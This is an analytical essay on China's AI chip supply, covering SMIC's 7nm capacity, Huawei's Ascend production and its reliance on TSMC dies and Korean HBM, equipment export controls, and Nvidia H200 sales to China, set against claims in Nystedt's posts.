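Phone chips and AI chips compete for SMIC's advanced lines. At a defect density of 0.14, one wafer yields about 514 working Kirins or 32 working Ascend dies, so an Ascend die has to bring in about 16 times as much as a Kirin for the wafer to earn the same. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gave relatively little of its capacity to Ascend because phone processors made better business sense. They thought this could change quickly. Oppo and Xiaomi can still have phone chips made at TSMC, so China doesn't need SMIC for all of its phones, and Huawei could make fewer phones. Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, also wants wafers from SMIC.

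By mid-2026 SMIC had little spare capacity. TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter. Revenue rose 36% from a year earlier to $3.006 billion, and gross margin rose from 20.4% to 25.3%, according to AnySilicon. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) reports that SMIC expected shipments to keep growing in the third quarter.

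These results are weak evidence about 7nm production. TrendForce, citing the South China Morning Post, attributes much of the unexpected demand to older types of chip that support AI processors. SMIC shipped 2.87 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers in the quarter, or about 425,000 a month when converted to 300mm wafers. Even SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 advanced wafers a month would be about a seventh of that. SMIC's company-wide margin can therefore rise while the yield on Ascend dies stays poor.

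On 29 December 2025, SMIC announced that $7.8 billion would go into SMIC South, the subsidiary that runs its 7nm process. Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) reports that the money comes from SMIC, China's national chip fund (the "Big Fund") and state-backed funds in Shanghai. Investment on this scale suggests that SMIC and the state expect to sell many more advanced wafers, though new machines take time to install and tune.

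Other factories may add to the supply. SMIC is reportedly licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, which ran at 102.8% of its rated capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Hua Hong would therefore probably need new equipment to make 7nm chips on a large scale, and a licence doesn't provide the experience needed to reduce defects. Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues cite reporting that these factories' combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026, and put Huawei's spending on wafer equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024. Spending is easier to estimate than the output of working chips, and the forecast assumes that several new factories would succeed at once.

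### The machines, and Nystedt's October 2025 post

All of these plans depend on foreign equipment. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained data from the five largest toolmakers: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States. China spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. That was 39% of their worldwide revenue. The committee is a political body arguing for tighter controls, but the sales figures come from the companies, so they are better evidence than most of what is available about SMIC.

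Nystedt's summary applied a 45% figure from the report to non-US toolmakers. The figure is the share of Chinese revenue that four of the five toolmakers received from companies under US restrictions from 2022 to 2024. The four exclude Applied Materials, according to a note in the report, so they include the US companies KLA and Lam. The mistake is understandable because the figure appears under a finding about non-US toolmakers. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) incorrectly applied the same figure to all five toolmakers.

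The error matters because the 45% in Nystedt's post counts every customer under restrictions by February 2025, including those that were free to buy at the time of sale. By that measure American companies were just as involved as foreign ones. Such customers provided 20% of worldwide revenue at KLA and Lam in 2024, and 19% at ASML and Tokyo Electron. The foreign companies stand out only in sales to customers that were already under restrictions, which the 45% doesn't measure separately. In 2024 ASML sold these customers $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, compared with $786 million for the three US companies together.

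In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted sales to China of ASML's three best immersion DUV machines. The older NXT:1980i, which can also make 7nm chips, needed a US licence only if it was going to certain advanced factories, such as SMIC South. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The buyers purportedly wanted them for older types of chip, but the committee worries that SMIC will use such machines for 7nm and recommends banning them from the whole country.

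The main argument against a ban is that some tools make both advanced and ordinary chips, and the committee accepts that country-wide controls on these tools would also affect production of older chips. A ban would also give Chinese toolmakers a protected market. The committee replies that Beijing already supports them as heavily as it can, and that China has yet to produce a commercially viable DUV machine. ASML told the committee that using its DUV machines to make 5nm and 3nm chips would probably give an "economically unjustifiable" yield. This is less reassuring about 7nm chips, which SMIC already makes for paying customers.

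A ban would come late, because Chinese factories would keep the machines they have already bought. It could still slow expansion towards SemiAnalysis's 80,000 wafers a month, and controls on spare parts and servicing might also affect output from existing lines. Congress has been considering the MATCH Act, which would push the Netherlands and Japan to match US controls on equipment that China can't yet reliably make. According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026), neither chamber had held a floor vote on it by 22 July 2026, and the list of machines it would cover could still change.

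## Who made Huawei's Ascend chips and how much AI computing China can build

On 17 April 2025 Nystedt posted a thread about CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips into one computer. He was summarising a report that SemiAnalysis had published the day before, and the five main claims are SemiAnalysis's, not his:

- CloudMatrix 384 beats the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's equivalent system.
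- TSMC made most of the Ascend 910B and 910C chips.
- Samsung supplied the memory.
- Chinese chipmaking is improving fast because Chinese companies can easily buy equipment.
- The US must act quickly.

The claims about TSMC and Samsung have held up best. Huawei beats Nvidia only when whole systems are compared. Chinese factories have expanded, but a memory shortage has probably limited Huawei's output more than chipmaking has.

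### What "beats Nvidia" means

CloudMatrix 384 delivers about 300 petaflops, compared with 180 for the NVL72, which has 72 chips. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second, here on 16-bit numbers.) The totals follow from the speeds of the individual chips, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives as 780 teraflops for the 910C and 2,500 for Nvidia's B200:

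384 × 780 teraflops ≈ 300 petaflops

72 × 2,500 teraflops = 180 petaflops

Each Huawei chip is less than a third as fast, so Huawei uses more than five times as many. Its system also has about 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory.

By the usual figure, Huawei's system uses 3.9 times the power of Nvidia's for 1.67 times the computing, or roughly 2.3 times the energy per calculation. (A later copy of SemiAnalysis's report has 4.1 and 2.5.) SemiAnalysis considers this tolerable because China has plenty of power but is short of chips. That's fair about the power, but the system also needs five times as many chips as Nvidia's, which is a drawback when chips are scarce.

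A buyer who could get Nvidia's hardware could instead install two NVL72s, which would provide 360 petaflops for about half the power of one CloudMatrix. But the two NVL72s would not share a single fast network. According to Epoch AI, an Nvidia chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to chips in its own rack but only 100 to chips in other racks, while CloudMatrix maintains 400 across all 384 chips. This gives CloudMatrix an advantage for models that have to be spread over more than 72 chips.

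Software reduces the advantage in practice. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Calling a chip "made in China" can mean that a Chinese company designed it, that a factory in China fabricated it, or that all its parts and the machines used to make them came from China. Only the design of the Ascend 910C is entirely Chinese. Most of its logic dies came from TSMC, and its memory came from South Korea. Even a 910C with SMIC dies would depend on American, Dutch and Japanese machines.

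US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. SemiAnalysis says Huawei got around them by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. These wafers provided about 2.9 million Ascend dies at around $170 each, enough for 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million two-die 910Cs. SemiAnalysis also mentions a rumour that a different intermediary was still supplying Huawei with TSMC wafers, but could not verify it.

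SemiAnalysis had earlier called the volume from TSMC low compared with SMIC's, so its April 2025 report was a large revision. The new evidence was fairly strong, because every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies. Huawei may have used its TSMC dies first and SMIC's later, so this evidence doesn't establish TSMC's exact share.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The 2024 chips needed at most 760,000 dies, and the 2025 chips about 1.46 million. The total of 2.2 million is well below TSMC's 2.9 million, so TSMC could have supplied every Ascend shipped in those two years, even with substantial packaging losses. This is a rough check, but the claim that TSMC made most of them seems right. Ascend shipments through the end of 2025 are therefore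 very weak evidence of SMIC's yield.

SMIC's own contribution is much less clear, because Patel and colleagues contradict themselves about 2025. In one passage, they expect SMIC to make dies for about 1.5 million Ascends. In another, they say Huawei could have produced only 1.175 million even if it had enough memory for all its dies, including TSMC's.

Huawei also seems to have used TSMC for other parts of its systems. Patel and colleagues believe that shell companies obtained network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC, and that the processors were made on the more advanced 5nm process. If so, a system full of SMIC-made Ascends could still depend on chips from Taiwan.

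### Memory for the chips

Even if SMIC made the 1.9 million good dies a year needed for 960,000 910Cs, Huawei would still need 7.7 million stacks of HBM, eight for each chip. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (the memory from which HBM is built), to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 chips, leaving the other 710,000 without HBM.

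Huawei could put off this problem because China had stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the US announcement of HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance. Nystedt's thread was right about Samsung, but Samsung may not have been the only supplier. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found memory from both Samsung and SK Hynix, the other large Korean maker.

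Some foreign memory kept reaching China after the ban. The controls covered HBM sold by itself, but companies could still ship it in a package with a sufficiently weak processor. SemiAnalysis alleged in April 2025 that Samsung's distributor CoAsia was supplying HBM to Faraday, a design-services company, which had it packaged with a cheap 16nm die. The solder was weak enough for Chinese companies to remove the memory easily. Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed by September.

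Smugglers evidently still use this method. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that they attach Korean memory to useless processors, ship the packages to Hong Kong and have couriers carry them into mainland China. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, so it's better evidence of scarcity than of how much memory is smuggled.

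Huawei's other response was to design a chip that needs less bandwidth. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the prompt, which is mostly calculation. It then writes the answer piece by piece and has to read its weights from memory again at each step. The Ascend 950PR is meant for the first stage and the 950DT for the second:

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
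| Peak speed on 4-bit numbers | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB (also a 96 GB version) |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Likely type of memory | Similar to LPDDR, a cheaper memory | HBM |

Both use the same logic dies from SMIC. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory its own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 950PR may therefore be the first high-volume Ascend whose logic and memory both come from Chinese factories.

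The 950DT's memory is harder to trace. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in November 2026, and that Huawei doesn't name the source of its HBM. The next chip appears to depend even more on foreign supply. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that its Ascend 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. (SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.)

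### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Estimates of Ascend production vary even more than estimates of SMIC's yield. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, the former US official Chris McGuire cites a Commerce Department estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year. He also cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei would make 600,000 in 2026, double its 2025 output.

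| Year | Source | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 |
| 2025 | Commerce Department | 200,000 |
| 2025 | Bloomberg (implied) | about 300,000 |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 |
| 2026 | Bloomberg | 600,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, unlimited HBM | over 5 million |

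The low figures for 2025 might count only what Huawei could make with SMIC's dies, while the higher ones also include chips made with TSMC's dies. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 would then be compatible with 800,000 shipments. This is a guess, and Patel and colleagues considered the department's figure wrong.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 looks the most plausible. It matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations, and Epoch AI breaks it down by type of memory: 750,000 950PRs without HBM, 430,000 910Cs using HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. Patel and colleagues had forecast that output would fall in 2026. They seem to have been about right on Chinese HBM, but they didn't allow for a chip that doesn't need HBM. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM are the least certain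 part of Epoch AI's estimate, because Downing reported that China still had no volume production of HBM in November.

Epoch AI does not give a chip count for 2027, but its assumptions allow a rough estimate. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 55,000 at the end of 2027, and it allows five months from wafer to finished chip. If growth is steady, Chinese HBM could support about 800,000 chips in 2027 at 96 GB each, the amount in the smaller 950DT. Huawei will probably put more memory on each chip, which would lower the number, while 950PRs and smuggled memory would add to it.

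Demand far exceeds supply. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that customers couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200 with domestic chips. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 when it calculated that Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. At the new price, the ratio would be about six.

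*华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (金角财经, 2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, also says Ascend supply falls far short of domestic demand. Huawei says it has deployed over 1,000 of its large 910C systems and that its 950 systems are in commercial use at scale. At 384 chips each, 1,000 systems would contain 384,000 910Cs, well within the production estimates. Another Huawei executive, Richard Yu, said China's advanced factories couldn't meet demand for both phone and AI chips. So logic may still be a constraint alongside memory, contrary to what Patel and colleagues expected.

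### Two readings of the gap with Nvidia

Epoch AI compares the companies in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's speed by that of Nvidia's 2022 H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, and the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026 equal 23 million. By this measure, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

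Even a large increase in memory would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia, because Nvidia also gets more computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times the computing power of Huawei chips made with Chinese HBM. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers that year, it would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

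McGuire (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to Congress, using the companies' published plans. He estimated that the best Chinese AI chip had 20% of the power of the best American one, and that this would fall to 4% by the end of 2027. On ChinaTalk, he multiplied that gap by Nvidia's expected sales of 7 to 8 million chips in 2027 and concluded that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips to match them. He acknowledged that this assumes both companies make only their best chips. Nvidia's plans have slipped since then, and Epoch AI now expects a gap of 17.5 times in 2027 rather than McGuire's 26. With that smaller gap, Huawei would need around 130 million chips, which is still far more than SMIC could make.

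Huawei has moved faster than McGuire expected. He thought it would not match the H100 until the last quarter of 2027, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT, which should be about as fast as the H100, is now due in the first quarter of that year.

The case for a fast ramp is mostly about how many logic dies China could make. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2026 that China's existing DUV machines could almost certainly print the 1.6 million Ascend dies Huawei wanted that year. It estimated that the roughly 90 immersion machines China bought in 2024 could support several million 7nm-class wafers a year. This looks too high. Each machine can make at most 2.4 million passes a year, and a wafer needs around 100 passes, so 90 machines could process about 2.2 million wafers a year if they never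 stopped and did every step. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the machines could still process more than the 50,000 wafers needed for 1.6 million dies, assuming 32 good dies per wafer.

Patel and colleagues make the most ambitious version of this argument, forecasting over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if HBM were unlimited. A 910C equals about 0.79 of an H100, so 5 million would equal roughly 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output. The two readings are therefore closer than they seem. The American Enterprise Institute itself puts China at 1% to 2% of the US-led chip industry's capacity, and the disagreement is mainly about how quickly that share could grow if China got more memory and kept its machines running.

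This matters for the last two claims in Nystedt's thread. China's purchases of foreign equipment did increase its capacity to make logic dies, as SemiAnalysis argued. But a few months later, Patel and colleagues wrote that export controls had constrained Chinese chip production because of the HBM ban. The case for acting quickly is strongest for HBM smuggling and the tools CXMT needs to make its own HBM, since these affect how many Ascends Huawei can finish next year. The American Enterprise Institute also wants to stop ASML from servicing the lithography machines China already has.

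### Nvidia's H200 and China's total supply

China can also add AI computing power by importing chips. Nystedt posted about H200 sales to China in January 2026, the month the US began reviewing export applications for the chip case by case. Washington seemed to be the main obstacle to sales then, but Beijing has since done more to keep the chips out.

The US approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but few chips arrived at first. 金角财经 reports that licensed H200 shipments brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that August. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its US licence, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

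By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne and based on two unnamed sources. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's entire 2026 output.

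The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, though. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and less than $0.9 billion the previous quarter. The RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful Nvidia card, has a sticker price of about $12,000, so 600,000 H200s should be worth more than $7 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted many of them as sales, or the sources overestimated the stockpile.

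On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, adds that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are still trying to buy from Nvidia, and have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, which comply with the export rules.
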